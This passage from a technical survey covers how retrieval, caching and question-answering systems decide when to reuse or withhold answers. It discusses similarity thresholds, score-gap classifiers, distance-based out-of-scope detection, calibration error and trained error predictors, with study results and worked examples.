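A tuned threshold can appear to work very well on labelled pairs of questions. *An Ensemble Embedding Approach for Improving Semantic Caching Performance in LLM-based Systems* (2025) reports that a threshold of 0.80 separated duplicate from non-duplicate questions in the test set with minimal overlap. The researchers chose this threshold for the best balance between false matches and missed duplicates.

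*TweakLLM* (2025) gives a less favourable result for GPTCache, an open-source semantic cache, on question pairs from Quora. At a threshold of 0.70, about 10% of reused answers would not have addressed the user's question. Raising the threshold to 0.97 and adding a reranker cut that share to 3%, but the cache then found only about a fifth of the duplicates. A single threshold applies the same compromise to every entry, so Schroeder and colleagues designed vCache to learn a separate threshold for each one.

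### From labelled pairs to a working cache

Tests on labelled pairs can make a cache look more reliable than it is. Baral and colleagues, mostly at the database company Redis, gave the same models two tests based on 74,265 sentence pairs, 45% of which matched in meaning.

In the first test, which was the usual one, a model scored each pair, and the researchers measured precision and recall at every threshold. Precision is the share of accepted pairs that are duplicates, and recall is the share of duplicates that the model accepts. The area under the precision-recall curve (PR-AUC) is 1 if every duplicate pair scores above every non-duplicate pair.

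The second test simulated a cache. The researchers took one sentence from each pair as a candidate, stored the distinct candidates together, and used the other sentences as queries. For each query, an embedding model found the 50 closest candidates, which a reranker re-sorted in some runs. The cache served the top candidate if its score reached the threshold. The researchers counted the reuse as valid only if that candidate was paired with the query and had the same meaning.

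They summarised the second test with a measure called P-CHR AUC, short for the area under the precision–cache hit ratio curve:

$$\text{P-CHR AUC} = \int_0^1 \text{Precision}(c)\, dc$$

Here $c$ is the cache hit ratio, which is the same as coverage, and precision is the share of reuses that are valid. Since precision is 1 minus risk, the measure equals 1 minus the area under the risk-coverage curve. For example, suppose the help desk answers the library's ten test questions in order from the highest score to the lowest. Precision after each answer is 1, 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on, ending at 6/10, and the average of the ten values is 0.71. If the six right answers had the six highest scores, the average would be 0.89.

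Even a perfect order therefore doesn't reach 1, because high coverage forces the system to answer questions that it cannot answer correctly. Let $p$ be the share of queries with a valid match in the store. A perfect cache serves all of these first, so its precision is 1 until coverage reaches $p$. After that, every further reuse is wrong, and precision falls to $p/c$. The highest possible area is

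$$\int_0^p 1\, dc + \int_p^1 \frac{p}{c}\, dc = p(1 - \ln p)$$

With $p = 0.45$, the ceiling is 0.81. It would be 0.52 in a store that covered only 20% of the queries, so results from caches with different shares of repeated questions are not comparable.

Models that did well on pairs often did badly in the simulated cache. The reranker figures in the table are averages over nine embedding models, which scored 0.383 on average without a reranker.

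| Model | Labelled pairs (PR-AUC) | Simulated cache (P-CHR AUC) |
|---|---|---|
| Best embedding model, without a reranker | 0.833 | 0.445 |
| Redis reranker trained to classify pairs, 1 million pairs | 0.816 | 0.290 |
| The same, 40 million pairs | 0.748 | 0.171 |
| Redis reranker trained to rank candidates, 1 million pairs | 0.824 | 0.353 |
| ColBERTv2.0, a reranker that compares texts piece by piece | 0.515 | 0.403 |

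The scores of 0.816 and 0.290 are not directly comparable, because the two measures have different upper limits and test different things. But the reranker did worse than the embedding models alone, so an operator who chose it for its result on labelled pairs would have used more computation and got a worse cache.

One explanation for the problem is that the rerankers sometimes give a wrong candidate a very high score. A model scores only one candidate per query in the pair test but 50 in the cache, where a single bad score is enough to cause a false match. With the best embedding model, the classifying reranker's result fell from 0.435 with two candidates to 0.337 with 50. Baral and colleagues instead attribute the problem to where a model places its scores on the scale. That explanation is less direct and fits their measure poorly, because P-CHR AUC depends only on the order of the scores.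 They show that recalibrating the scores with temperature scaling does not change the result at all.

The absolute figures are probably too low. A cache that always found the paired sentence when it was valid, but scored its matches at random, would get 0.45. No model reached that, so the top candidate must often have been a different sentence. Some of those sentences may have been equally good matches that the test counted as errors.

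Although ColBERTv2.0 had the worst result on labelled pairs, it did best among the rerankers on average. The researchers attribute this to the softmax they applied to its scores for the 50 candidates. Applying the same softmax to other rerankers recovered much of their lost performance. Softmax discards the overall level of the scores but preserves the best candidate's lead over the others. In this cache, that lead was more useful than the candidates' individual scores.

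### Using the whole list of scores

Researchers who favour match scores can reply that a system should use the whole list of scores, not only the highest. A stored question that fits should score well above the rest, but if the topic is missing from the store, many entries may be about equally poor matches. In the library's example, the Tuesday question scored 0.88 against the weekday entry and 0.36 against the next best, a gap of 0.52. For the dog question, the two highest scores were 0.41 and 0.33, a gap of 0.08.

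Veselý, Průšek and Franc (2026), in *Your Retriever Already Knows*, tested this idea on document search for the Czech nuclear regulator. The regulator's rules forbid sending its data to outside language models, so it needed a warning that took little computation and could run locally. The document store held 517 pages from five regulatory documents. A language model wrote 1,510 questions, 500 of them about topics the documents did not cover.

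The researchers' method calculates 24 features for each question. Fifteen describe the shape of the score list. One of these, for example, is the gap between the first and second scores as a share of the gap between the first and tenth:

$$\text{gap concentration} = \frac{s_1 - s_2}{s_1 - s_{10}}$$

One feature is close to 1 if a single page stands out and close to 0 if the top two pages score almost the same. Another five features describe the text of the question, such as its length and whether it contains numbers. The last four describe the general level of the scores and include the top score. A classifier trained on 1,208 of the questions combined all 24 features into one estimate of whether the top pages contained a complete answer.

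The test set was the remaining 302 questions, 100 of which were unanswerable. The table gives AUROC for two tasks. The first is to tell answerable questions from unanswerable ones. The second is to predict, for answerable questions only, whether the search put a page with the full answer among its top five.

| Method | Answerable or unanswerable | Search succeeded, answerable questions only |
|---|---|---|
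| Top score alone | 0.489 | 0.636 |
| Classifier with six older statistics of the scores | 0.887 | 0.771 |
| Classifier with all 24 features | 0.934 | 0.764 |

The top score was useless for detecting unanswerable questions, because their best pages scored as high as those for answerable ones. The full method did very well, reaching 0.934, but it used the wording of the questions as well as the shape of the scores. The six older statistics, which include the average and variance of the top scores, are a better test of shape alone because they don't use the wording. They reached 0.887, so most of the improvement seems to come from the scores.

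The features were only moderately good at the second task, detecting whether the search had found the answer when the documents contained it. The unanswerable questions were also synthetic and about topics entirely absent from the store, which are easier to detect than near misses. In the library example, the Saturday question scored 0.93 and 0.38 against its two closest entries. This gap of 0.55 is larger than the gap for the Tuesday question, so a method based on gaps would be more confident in the wrong answer.

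Veselý and colleagues also tested the method on 14,514 questions from eight other collections. When they trained a classifier on questions from the same collection, the average AUROC was 0.856, compared with 0.593 for the top score alone. When they trained it on seven collections and tested it on the eighth, the average fell to 0.706. The features take two milliseconds per question to compute, but the operator needs labelled questions from the system's own field for the best results. The researchers tested only one embedding model, so another model's score lists might be less informative.

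A gap without a trained classifier helps much less. *The Magnitude Mirage* (2026) reports a test on BRIGHT in which one language model wrote answers from the top five documents and another judged whether they were correct. Averaged over the retrievers, the top score predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.513, compared with 0.573 for a gap measure based on the top 25 scores. In one extreme case, selecting the 10% of questions with the highest top scores from one retriever gave 39.1% correct answers, about 26 points lower than answering every question. Selecting by the gap measure instead gave 76.8%.

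*Predictable Failure in Multi-Hop Retrieval* (2026) applies the same idea to questions that need facts from several passages. Its features include how far the top passage's score is above the others and how well a follow-up search scores. The top score has another limit on such questions, because it can be high even when a required passage is missing. In the paper's tests on MuSiQue, a collection of such questions, 39.5% of the searches missed at least one required passage.

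In a question-matching system, gap measures, like softmax, can be misleading when several stored wordings of one question score almost the same. The designer therefore has to group entries that share an answer before measuring the gap.

### Why the results differ

RePAQ's results don't contradict the later ones, because the studies tested different scores on different tasks:

| Study | What the system searched | Questions | What counted as success |
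|---|---|---|---|
| Lewis and colleagues | 65 million question-answer pairs | Short factual questions | The stored answer matched a reference answer |
| Abdallah and colleagues | Documents for 12 tasks | Problems that require reasoning | A relevant document was in the top ten |
| Baral and colleagues | Sentences from labelled pairs | The other sentences of those pairs | The top match was the paired sentence, with the same meaning |
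| Veselý and colleagues | Pages of documents | Synthetic and benchmark questions | A page with the full answer was in the top five or ten |

RePAQ's stored question-answer pairs made its match score unusually reliable. The generated pairs contained more than 90% of the answers in the Natural Questions validation set, and they had already passed an automatic check of their answers. Therefore, if a new question closely matched a stored one, the stored answer was likely to be right. Similarity is a weaker sign of relevance on BRIGHT, where a relevant document may look unlike the question. In the Redis cache, many sentences looked like the query but differed in meaning. Some came from a collection built by rearranging words, so two sentences could share nearly all their words without being duplicates.

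RePAQ's most accurate version also had an advantage over an ordinary match score, because its reranker read the stored answer and was trained on examples of right and wrong answers. The retrievers in Abdallah and colleagues' test compared separate embeddings of the question and document or, in BM25's case, the words they shared. Lewis and colleagues found that the scores of both RePAQ's retriever and its reranker were related to correctness, but these results are stronger evidence for a score trained to recognise right answers than for plain cosine similarity. Training alone is not enough. The Redis rerankers also read both texts together, but they were trained on labelled pairs and often failed when they had to choose among 50 candidates.

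The studies also compared their scores with different baselines. RePAQ's score outperformed FiD's confidence in its own answers, which Lewis and colleagues describe as poorly calibrated. A score can beat a weak baseline and still leave many errors, so RePAQ's ten-point lead at 50% coverage cannot be compared with an AUROC of 0.60.

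## Measuring how far a question lies from the stored data

A system can also look for unfamiliar questions directly, by measuring how far a new question lies from the questions the operator has. The match score is a crude measure of this distance because it compares the new question with one stored question at a time. More elaborate detectors use the whole group of familiar questions, and account for how tightly they cluster and in which directions their embeddings vary.

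A detector that measures distance from the stored data can learn from familiar questions alone. The classifier that Veselý and colleagues trained on lists of match scores needed labelled examples of questions the documents could not answer, which are hard to collect. Larson, Mahendran and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction*, paid people to write requests that a chatbot with 150 functions did not support, but only about 69% of those requests were actually unsupported. Podolskiy, Lipin and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Mahalanobis Distance for Transformer-Based Out-of-Domain Detection*, favour detectors that need no such examples, because users can word unsupported requests in too many ways for anyone to gather a good sample.

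The detector needs only the question's embedding, so it can also stop the system before the system returns an answer, carries out a command or runs a language model.

### Three ways to measure distance

The simplest detector measures the distance from the new question to its k-th nearest neighbour among the familiar ones. If every embedding has length 1, the match score determines this distance:

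$$\|q - e\|^2 = 2 - 2\,\text{sim}(q, e)$$

With $k = 1$, the detector therefore ranks questions exactly as the highest match score does, so it adds nothing. A larger $k$ requires several familiar questions nearby, so one stray entry can't make a strange question look familiar. But the operator must then store several wordings of each question. The library's store has only one wording per entry. The Tuesday question is 0.49 from its nearest neighbour and the dog question is 1.09 from its own, but their second-nearest neighbours are at 1.13 and 1.16. With $k = 2$, the two questions therefore look almost equally unfamiliar.

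Mahalanobis distance also takes account of how much the familiar questions vary in each direction. For a group with average embedding $\mu$, the distance of a new embedding $x$ is

$$D(x) = \sqrt{(x - \mu)^T \, \Sigma^{-1} (x - \mu)}$$

The covariance matrix $\Sigma$ records how much the group varies along each coordinate and how the coordinates vary together. Its inverse gives less weight to differences in directions where the group varies more.

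Suppose embeddings had only two coordinates, and that in a group centred on (0, 0) these were uncorrelated, with standard deviations of 2 and 0.5. The point (3, 0) is 3 units from the centre, or 1.5 standard deviations, so its Mahalanobis distance is 1.5. The point (0, 1.5) is 1.5 units from the centre, but that is three standard deviations, so its Mahalanobis distance is 3. A detector with a threshold of 2 would accept the first point and reject the second, although the first is farther from the centre in ordinary distance.

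$\Sigma$ is hard to estimate because real embeddings have hundreds of coordinates. For an embedding of 384 numbers, the matrix has 73,920 distinct entries, far more than 100 wordings of a question can determine. Podolskiy and colleagues estimate one $\Sigma$ from all the groups together, then measure the distance to the centre of each group and keep the smallest. *A Multi-cluster Boundary Learning Method for Out-of-Scope Intent Detection via MiniLM Embedding* (Xu, Kang and Lü, 2026) estimates $\Sigma$ separately for each group but ignores the correlations between coordinates, which leaves only 384 variances per group.

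A one-class model learns a boundary around the familiar examples and treats everything outside it as unfamiliar. A single boundary around a whole FAQ store might also enclose the empty space between topics, so a cluster model draws a boundary around each group instead. Xu and colleagues split the wordings of each request into two clusters and give every cluster a radius

$$r = m + \lambda s$$

where $m$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the Mahalanobis distances from the cluster's own questions to its centre. The detector divides the new question's distance from each centre by that cluster's radius and rejects the question if even the smallest result is above 1. In the two-coordinate example, suppose $m$ is 1.25, $s$ is 0.65 and $\lambda$ is 0.5. The radius is then about 1.58, so the point (3, 0) gets 0.95 and passes, while (0, 1.5) gets 1.90 and does not.

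### Tests on uncovered questions

*Detecting Non-covered Questions in Frequently Asked Questions Collections* (Karan and Šnajder, 2017) compared several ways to detect questions that a specialised FAQ collection does not cover: thresholds, one-class models, binary classifiers trained on both covered and uncovered questions, and a cluster model that used paraphrases of the queries. The cluster model did best. Its advantage over the binary classifiers suggests that a description of the covered questions can be more useful than a sample of uncovered ones. The tests represented text with word counts and word embeddings, so the ranking may not hold for modern embedding models.

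Later work relies heavily on CLINC150, a collection Larson and colleagues published in 2019. It holds 22,500 requests that express 150 intents, such as transferring money or asking whether food is still safe to eat. Another 1,200 requests, such as "how are my sports teams doing", are out of scope because they fit none of these intents. An intent resembles an FAQ entry with many stored wordings, and an out-of-scope request resembles a question the FAQ doesn't cover. Some of the out-of-scope requests were failed attempts to express one of the intents, and others came from prompts about topics on sites such as Quora and Wikipedia.

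In the 2019 tests, BERT, an early language model, chose the right intent for 96.2% of the supported requests, but a threshold on its softmax confidence caught only 52.3% of the out-of-scope ones. When Larson and colleagues trained BERT with an additional "out of scope" class, it caught 40.3% with 100 training examples of that class and 59.2% with 250. The threshold result probably understates BERT's ability, because they chose the threshold on a validation set in which only 100 of 3,100 requests were out of scope. Such a set favours a threshold that rejects few requests.

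Podolskiy and colleagues obtained far better results by measuring distance in RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, which they trained on the 150 intents. At a threshold that caught 95% of the out-of-scope requests, Mahalanobis distance wrongly rejected 6.8% of the supported ones, compared with 11.6% for softmax confidence from the same kind of network. AUROC was 0.984 for distance and 0.971 for softmax. Because these scores were close, much of the improvement over the 2019 results came from the network and the choice of threshold rather than the distance formula.

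Training on the intents had grouped the embeddings by intent, which suits distance measures. The average cosine similarity between a request and the centre of its own intent was 0.96, while the average between the centres of different intents was 0. Without good grouping, distance can do worse than softmax. On SNIPS, a collection with seven intents, Mahalanobis distance in an older type of network had an AUROC of 0.871, against 0.937 for softmax. A literature review, *Research and application of Transformer based anomaly detection model* (2024), also found mixed evidence. It concludes that Mahalanobis distance has some advantage in detecting out-of-distribution text, though its lead over cosine distance was slight in one of the studies reviewed.

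Xu and colleagues tested their cluster model by leaving some intents out of training and then treating them as out of scope. The table gives F1 for the rejected requests, which is high only if precision (the share of rejections that were correct) and recall (the share of out-of-scope requests that were rejected) are both high. Banking77 is a collection of bank customers' questions with 77 intents.

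| Method | CLINC150, 25% of intents known | CLINC150, 75% known | Banking77, 25% known | Banking77, 75% known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.593 | 0.639 | 0.394 | 0.461 |
| Nearest-neighbour method (KNNCL) | 0.936 | 0.821 | 0.793 | 0.514 |
| One boundary per intent (DA-ADB) | 0.932 | 0.860 | 0.866 | 0.694 |
| Xu and colleagues' clusters | 0.950 | 0.871 | 0.940 | 0.865 |

F1 depends on how common out-of-scope requests are, so the columns are not directly comparable. If a quarter of the Banking77 intents are known and three quarters of the test questions are therefore out of scope, a detector that rejects everything has an F1 of 0.86. When three quarters of the intents are known, the same detector has an F1 of 0.40. The cluster model's 0.865 in the last column is therefore a stronger result than the single-boundary method's 0.866 in the column before it. The nearest-neighbour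 method was also unreliable, with an F1 of only 0.07 to 0.15 on a third collection, of programming questions.

The cluster model was good at rejecting out-of-scope requests but handled supported requests worse than the single-boundary method did. With three quarters of the CLINC150 intents known, its average F1 on those intents was 0.663, compared with 0.884 for the single-boundary method. Xu and colleagues attribute the lower score to the small language models that classified the accepted requests, but wrongly rejected requests lower it too. The method also still used some out-of-scope requests to set $\lambda$.

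*DROID* (2025) describes a detector that openly uses examples from outside the known intents. With 100 such examples from general text and 100 synthetic ones, its F1 for unknown intents on Banking77 was about 0.94 when a quarter of the intents were known and 0.86 to 0.88 when three quarters were known, about the same as the cluster model's. For the known intents, the detector scored 0.82 to 0.89 when three quarters were known, compared with 0.70 for the cluster model. The two papers may have prepared the data differently, but the comparison gives an operator little reason to avoid outside examples when a few hundred are available.

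### The objection that distance measures the wrong thing

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that neither distance nor uncertainty can establish whether an input is out-of-distribution, meaning that it came from a different source than the training data. Distance measures how unusual the network's representation of the input is, while softmax confidence measures how uncertain the choice among known classes is. Training a network only to tell its known classes apart does not require it to retain the information needed to identify an input's source.

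Bayes' rule shows what is missing. Let $p_{\text{in}}(x)$ and $p_{\text{out}}(x)$ describe how likely the familiar and unfamiliar sources are to produce an input $x$, and let $\pi$ be the share of inputs that come from the unfamiliar source. Then

$$P(\text{out} \mid x) = \frac{\pi \, p_{\text{out}}(x)}{\pi \, p_{\text{out}}(x) + (1 - \pi) \, p_{\text{in}}(x)}$$

A detector trained only on familiar data can estimate $p_{\text{in}}$ but not $p_{\text{out}}$. In an example from the paper, inputs are single numbers. Familiar inputs follow a normal distribution centred on 0 and unfamiliar ones a normal distribution centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. If the two kinds are equally common, an input of 2 has an 88% chance of being unfamiliar, and an input of −2 has about a 0.2% chance. A distance detector gives both inputs the same score because they are equally far from the familiar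 centre.

In one experiment, researchers trained an image classifier on photographs of airplanes, cats and trucks. It was right about 95% of the time. They then showed it dogs and tried to separate them from the familiar images using Mahalanobis distance. The AUROC was 0.537, barely better than the 0.5 expected from guessing. Dogs share most of the features that distinguish a cat from an airplane or a truck, and the classifier's training had never required it to distinguish cats from dogs.

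Even when a network's features contain the necessary information, it may be unclear which of them a detector should use. In networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, Li and colleagues used the unfamiliar images themselves to select the most useful directions among the features. This raised AUROC for Mahalanobis distance by more than ten points on average. But a selection that helped with one unfamiliar collection made detection worse on others, so making the right selection would require knowing what kind of unfamiliar image to expect. In one network, detection also improved steadily as the researchers gradually replaced the measured covariance with an equal spread in all directions, which turns Mahalanobis distance into ordinary distance.

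In one test with text, uncertainty failed to identify unfamiliar examples. BART, the language model mentioned earlier as a system without a store, had learned from the Multi-NLI collection to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Detectors based on BART's uncertainty, with thresholds set to accept 95% of familiar examples, also accepted more than 95% of the examples from SNLI, a different collection.

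Li and colleagues went on to test the usual remedies:

| Remedy | Result |
|---|---|
| Combining distance with softmax confidence | Helped with some networks and collections, but not consistently |
| Training the network to be uncertain about outside examples | Detected most kinds of unseen class better, but lost more than 10% of its accuracy on altered images of known classes |
| Measuring uncertainty about the network's own parameters | Detection became worse as familiar training data increased |
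| Adding a class for everything else | Worked only when the unseen inputs resembled the examples of that class |
| Larger networks and more training data | Progress was slow, and the largest network still had features that could not fully separate familiar from unfamiliar images |
| Modelling how likely familiar inputs are | A better model of familiar data did not reliably detect unfamiliar data better |

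The additional class is the closest equivalent to a "none of these" entry in an FAQ store. The researchers trained a classifier to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of everything else. It correctly assigned bottles and cans to the additional class but often failed with hamsters and mice, which have more in common with porcupines than with cups. Similarly, if a library trained its system on examples of uncovered questions about parking and food, the system would learn little about how to reject one about Saturday opening hours.

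Most of this evidence comes from image classifiers with fixed classes. A general-purpose embedding model is trained on much more varied material and may keep distinctions that the classifier of airplanes, cats and trucks lost. Li and colleagues accept that extensive training over many classes generally improves detection, but found that it does not remove the problem.

### Why an imperfect detector can still be useful

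An operator mostly wants to prevent wrong answers, and identifying a question's source is only a means to that end. A distance detector is therefore useful if the system is wrong more often on the questions the detector flags than on the rest. SNLI, for example, poses the same task as BART's training data. Accepting its examples counts as an error when the detector is tested on identifying the source, but it may do no harm, and rejecting them all might discard many right answers.

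Ko, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Dense Retrievers Be Updated in Evolving Corpora?*, count a document as out-of-distribution if the retriever does not place it among the top results for a question to which it is relevant. Their method tries to predict such failures when new documents arrive, before anyone has asked about them. It treats each document as a question, randomly blanks out part of its embedding, and takes the nearest other documents as presumed matches. It then calculates how much the retriever's usual training procedure would change the model if given these matches. A large change suggests that the retriever represents the document poorly.

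Across ten test collections, the average retrieval score with a retriever called BGE was 73.5 for all documents and 65.0 for those the method flagged. The gap varied widely between collections. On DBPedia, the scores were 59.7 and 31.5, but on a collection of Quora questions both were 99.7, so a flag there would not have helped an operator predict failures. Although the method used documents rather than stored questions, the overall result shows that a measure of unfamiliarity can predict failures without reliably identifying the source of a text.

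The number of false alarms also depends on how often users ask out-of-scope questions. Suppose a chatbot used Podolskiy and colleagues' detector at the threshold that caught 95% of out-of-scope requests and wrongly rejected 6.8% of supported ones. If 50 of every 1,000 requests were out of scope, the detector would catch about 48 of them and reject about 65 supported requests, so more than half of its rejections would be wrong. That may be acceptable if a person can handle the 113 rejected requests, and wrong rejections would matter less in a semantic cache.

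### Distant questions and near misses

These detectors work best on questions about subjects that the stored data does not cover at all. The CLINC150 dataset contains many such questions, so results on it overstate how well the detectors would work in a specialised chatbot. Zhang, Hashimoto and colleagues (2021), in *Are Pre-trained Transformers Robust in Intent Classification?*, checked 100 of its out-of-scope requests and found that only four related to banking and none to credit cards.

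To test harder cases, the researchers removed 27 of Banking77's 77 intents and used the questions that expressed them as near misses. These were banking questions, but the remaining 50 intents did not cover them. The distant questions came from CLINC150's out-of-scope set. The detector was a threshold on softmax confidence, not a distance, and RoBERTa had only ten training examples per intent:

| Out-of-scope questions | Share caught | Share of rejections that were correct | Supported questions answered with the right intent |
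|---|---|---|---|
| Distant | 94.0% | 73.3% | 70.3% |
| Near misses | 79.1% | 55.8% | 59.7% |

In a related test on CLINC150's banking intents, RoBERTa became more confident about near misses when it had the full training set instead of five examples per intent. Shared keywords did not fully explain the errors. The researchers hid the words that often appeared in both of two easily confused intents, which reduced one request to "my water" followed by a blank. The network still assigned it to the intent for checking a bill's balance, with a confidence of 0.84.

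Distance can do better than this on near misses if the operator has enough wordings of each question. Xu and colleagues hid some Banking77 intents from their cluster model. Questions with those intents were also about banking, and the model rejected them with an F1 of 0.865 even when its training covered three quarters of the intents. But it had roughly 100 training questions per intent, and many FAQ stores have ten or fewer.

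Some unfamiliar questions resemble a known intent more closely than one banking intent resembles another. Podolskiy and colleagues report, among other errors, that their detector accepted "read my friend's text message" as a request to send a text message, and a question about Jennifer Aniston's age as one about the chatbot's age.

Adding more wordings might not help with the library's Saturday question at all. Suppose the librarians add versions of the weekday question that name each day from Monday to Friday, all with the same answer. The cluster then spreads out in whatever direction the embedding uses to represent the day of the week. Mahalanobis distance gives little weight to differences in that direction, so replacing "Tuesday" with "Saturday" would hardly increase the distance, even though it changes the right answer.

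## Checking confidence against outcomes and training an error predictor

A distance detector can fail to flag the library's Saturday question, and it can withhold a correct answer because the question is oddly worded. An operator can target errors directly by keeping past answers and marking each one right or wrong, though this requires someone to judge them. These records show how well the system's confidence matches its accuracy. The operator can also use them to train a second model, an error predictor, to estimate whether each new answer is right.

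### Comparing confidence with results

To check calibration, researchers sort answers into bands by confidence and compare the average confidence in each band with the share of answers that are right. A reliability diagram plots one against the other. If confidence runs along the horizontal axis, a well-calibrated system's points lie on the diagonal and an overconfident system's points lie below it. The library's ten test answers, read as if their match scores were probabilities, give three bands:

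| Match score | Answers | Average score | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 or higher | 3 | 0.93 | 0.67 | 0.27 |
| 0.80 to 0.89 | 4 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.10 |
| Below 0.80 | 3 | 0.59 | 0.33 | 0.26 |

Expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number. Manggala, Mastakouri and colleagues (2024), in *QA-Calibration of Language Model Confidence Scores*, define it as the expected absolute difference between an answer's confidence and the accuracy of all answers with that confidence. With bands, the formula is

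$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n} \, |\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b|$$

where $n_b$ is the number of answers in band $b$ and $n$ is the total. For the library, this is 0.3 × 0.27 + 0.4 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0.26, or about 0.20. Real tests need far more answers per band.

A good ECE can hide serious errors, because it averages over all the questions in a band. Suppose a system gives 100 answers, all with a confidence of 0.80. Eighty are in-domain, meaning that the questions come from the same source as the system's training data, and 20 are out-of-distribution:

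| Questions | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Confidence compared with accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-domain | 80 | 72 | 90% | 10 points too low |
| Out-of-distribution | 20 | 8 | 40% | 40 points too high |
| All | 100 | 80 | 80% | Equal |

The pooled ECE is zero, although the confidence is wrong for both groups of questions. Manggala and colleagues propose measuring the gap within each group first and then averaging, which gives an error of 0.8 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.40 = 0.16. The pooled match between confidence and accuracy also depends on the mix of questions. If half were out-of-distribution, only 65% of the answers would be right at the same confidence of 0.80.

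*Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* (2024) describes a plausible case in which a language model is overconfident about academic citations and underconfident about state capitals, yet perfectly calibrated overall. Kamath and colleagues found a similar split in BERT after training it on SQuAD, a collection of questions about Wikipedia passages. At a confidence of 0.60, BERT was right about 80% of the time on SQuAD questions and 45% of the time on questions from other collections. The underconfidence on SQuAD was partly an artefact, because the test accepted several answers per question and the training data had only one. When the researchers accepted only one answer, BERT was well calibrated on SQuAD but still overconfident on the other collections.

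An operator should therefore check calibration separately for each topic or source of questions, as far as the number of marked answers allows.

### What rescaling can repair

The usual repair is to convert each score into a better probability with a formula fitted to marked answers. Platt scaling fits two numbers, $a$ and $b$:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(as + b)}}$$

Here $s$ is the original score and $p$ is the estimated probability that the answer is right. If right answers tend to have higher scores, $a$ is positive. With two outcomes, temperature scaling is a simpler version in which $s$ is the log-odds of the original confidence, $a$ is $1/T$ and $b$ is zero. At a temperature of 2, a confidence of 0.99 becomes 0.91, 0.90 becomes 0.75, and 0.60 becomes 0.55.

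These formulas are strictly increasing, so they keep the answers in the same order. Each threshold on the new scale accepts exactly the same answers as some threshold on the old scale, so AUROC and the risk-coverage curve stay the same. The Saturday question will outrank the Tuesday question whatever $a$ and $b$ the library chooses, as long as $a$ is positive. Isotonic regression, a more flexible method, can give two answers the same value but can't reverse their order. Temperature scaling can reorder a few questions when each has more than two candidate answers, because the top probability then depends on the scores of all the candidates.

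In the example of 100 answers, all the scores are the same, so no formula based on the scores alone can separate the in-domain answers from the others. An operator who knew where each question came from could assign 0.90 to the in-domain answers and 0.40 to the others. A threshold of 0.50 would then accept the 80 in-domain answers, 90% of which are right.

Manggala and colleagues get some of this extra information from embeddings. They divide the space of question-and-answer embeddings into regions and fit a separate correction in each, which can change how answers from different regions rank against each other. They report improvements of up to 30% in selective answering. But each region needs its own marked answers, and a question outside all the regions gets a correction fitted to the whole collection.

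A correction fitted to one kind of question may be wrong for another. *Calibrated Adaptation* (2026) found that temperature scaling was competitive on expected calibration error (ECE) when the researchers knew the new domain in advance, but they had to refit it for each domain. According to *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026), corrections carry over with little loss when confidence exceeds accuracy by a similar amount in both domains.

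### An error predictor for reading comprehension

In 2020, Kamath and colleagues built an error predictor to supply information that a single score lacks. Their question-answering system was the SQuAD-trained BERT, which picks an answer out of a passage. Each test mixed 4,000 SQuAD questions with 4,000 from a source not used in development, the unknown OOD set. The researchers also had 2,000 questions from a third source, the known OOD set, which represented unfamiliar questions a developer can foresee.

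Five datasets could serve as either the known or the unknown OOD set: Natural Questions, TriviaQA, NewsQA (questions about news articles), SearchQA (trivia questions combined with web text, as in TriviaQA), and HotpotQA (questions that need facts from several passages). Pairing each known set with each of the four remaining unknown sets gave 20 combinations, and the main results are averages over all of them.

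The baseline was maximum-probability confidence, the probability that BERT assigns to its chosen answer. The error predictor was a random forest, a model that combines the votes of many decision trees. It used seven features: the length of the passage, the length of the chosen answer, and BERT's five highest answer probabilities. It was trained on 1,600 SQuAD questions and 1,600 known OOD questions, each labelled by whether BERT had answered it correctly. The system abstained when the predicted chance of a correct answer was too low.

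The table shows how many of the test questions each method could answer while keeping 80% or 90% of its answers right:

| Method | Coverage at 80% accuracy | Coverage at 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum probability | 48.2% | 21.1% |
| Maximum probability, with known OOD questions added to BERT's training | 51.8% | 22.8% |
| Error predictor trained on SQuAD only | 53.7% | 26.7% |
| Error predictor trained on SQuAD and known OOD questions | 56.1% | 29.4% |
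| Perfect selector | 74.9% | 66.6% |

BERT answered about 60% of the test questions correctly. At 80% accuracy, a perfect selector would accept all of these answers plus enough wrong ones to make up a fifth of the total, which gives a coverage of 60/0.8, or about 75%. The error predictor closed a little under a third of the gap in coverage between maximum probability and this limit. At 90% accuracy, it closed less than a fifth of the corresponding gap.

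Training a predictor at all added 5.4 points at 80% accuracy, which was most of the improvement. The known OOD questions added another 2.4. A version that used more compute, running BERT 30 times per question with parts of the network randomly switched off, reached 60.0%.

The probabilities were the most useful features. Removing all of them lowered coverage at 80% accuracy to 24.6%. Removing only the passage length lowered it to 51.7%, perhaps because longer passages contain more possible wrong answers, and perhaps because typical lengths differ between collections, so length indicates the source. Removing only BERT's highest probability made almost no difference, since the other four probabilities nearly determine it.

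The predictor had almost no advantage when all the test questions came from one source, whether SQuAD or another. This fits the explanation that it mainly corrects for the difference between familiar and unfamiliar questions, which matters only when a system receives both. It outperformed maximum probability in all 20 combinations of known and unknown sets, by more when the two sets were alike. TriviaQA and SearchQA helped each other most, and no other collection helped much with HotpotQA.

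The 80% accuracy was again an average over unequal groups. About 89% of the answers to SQuAD questions were right, compared with 60% of the answers to unknown OOD questions. Answers to unfamiliar questions were therefore wrong 40% of the time, twice the error rate the operator had chosen.

The true error rate may be somewhat lower than the measured one. The researchers inspected 100 confident errors on TriviaQA, made by a predictor trained only on SQuAD and NewsQA. In 62 of them, BERT's answer was a valid alternative or differed only slightly in wording from the reference. The figure was 34 on HotpotQA.

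### Predicting the source instead of the error

Kamath and colleagues rejected plain outlier detection because it would make the system abstain on every unfamiliar question, including those it could answer correctly. BERT's accuracy on the five out-of-distribution collections ranged from 18% on SearchQA to 48% on TriviaQA.

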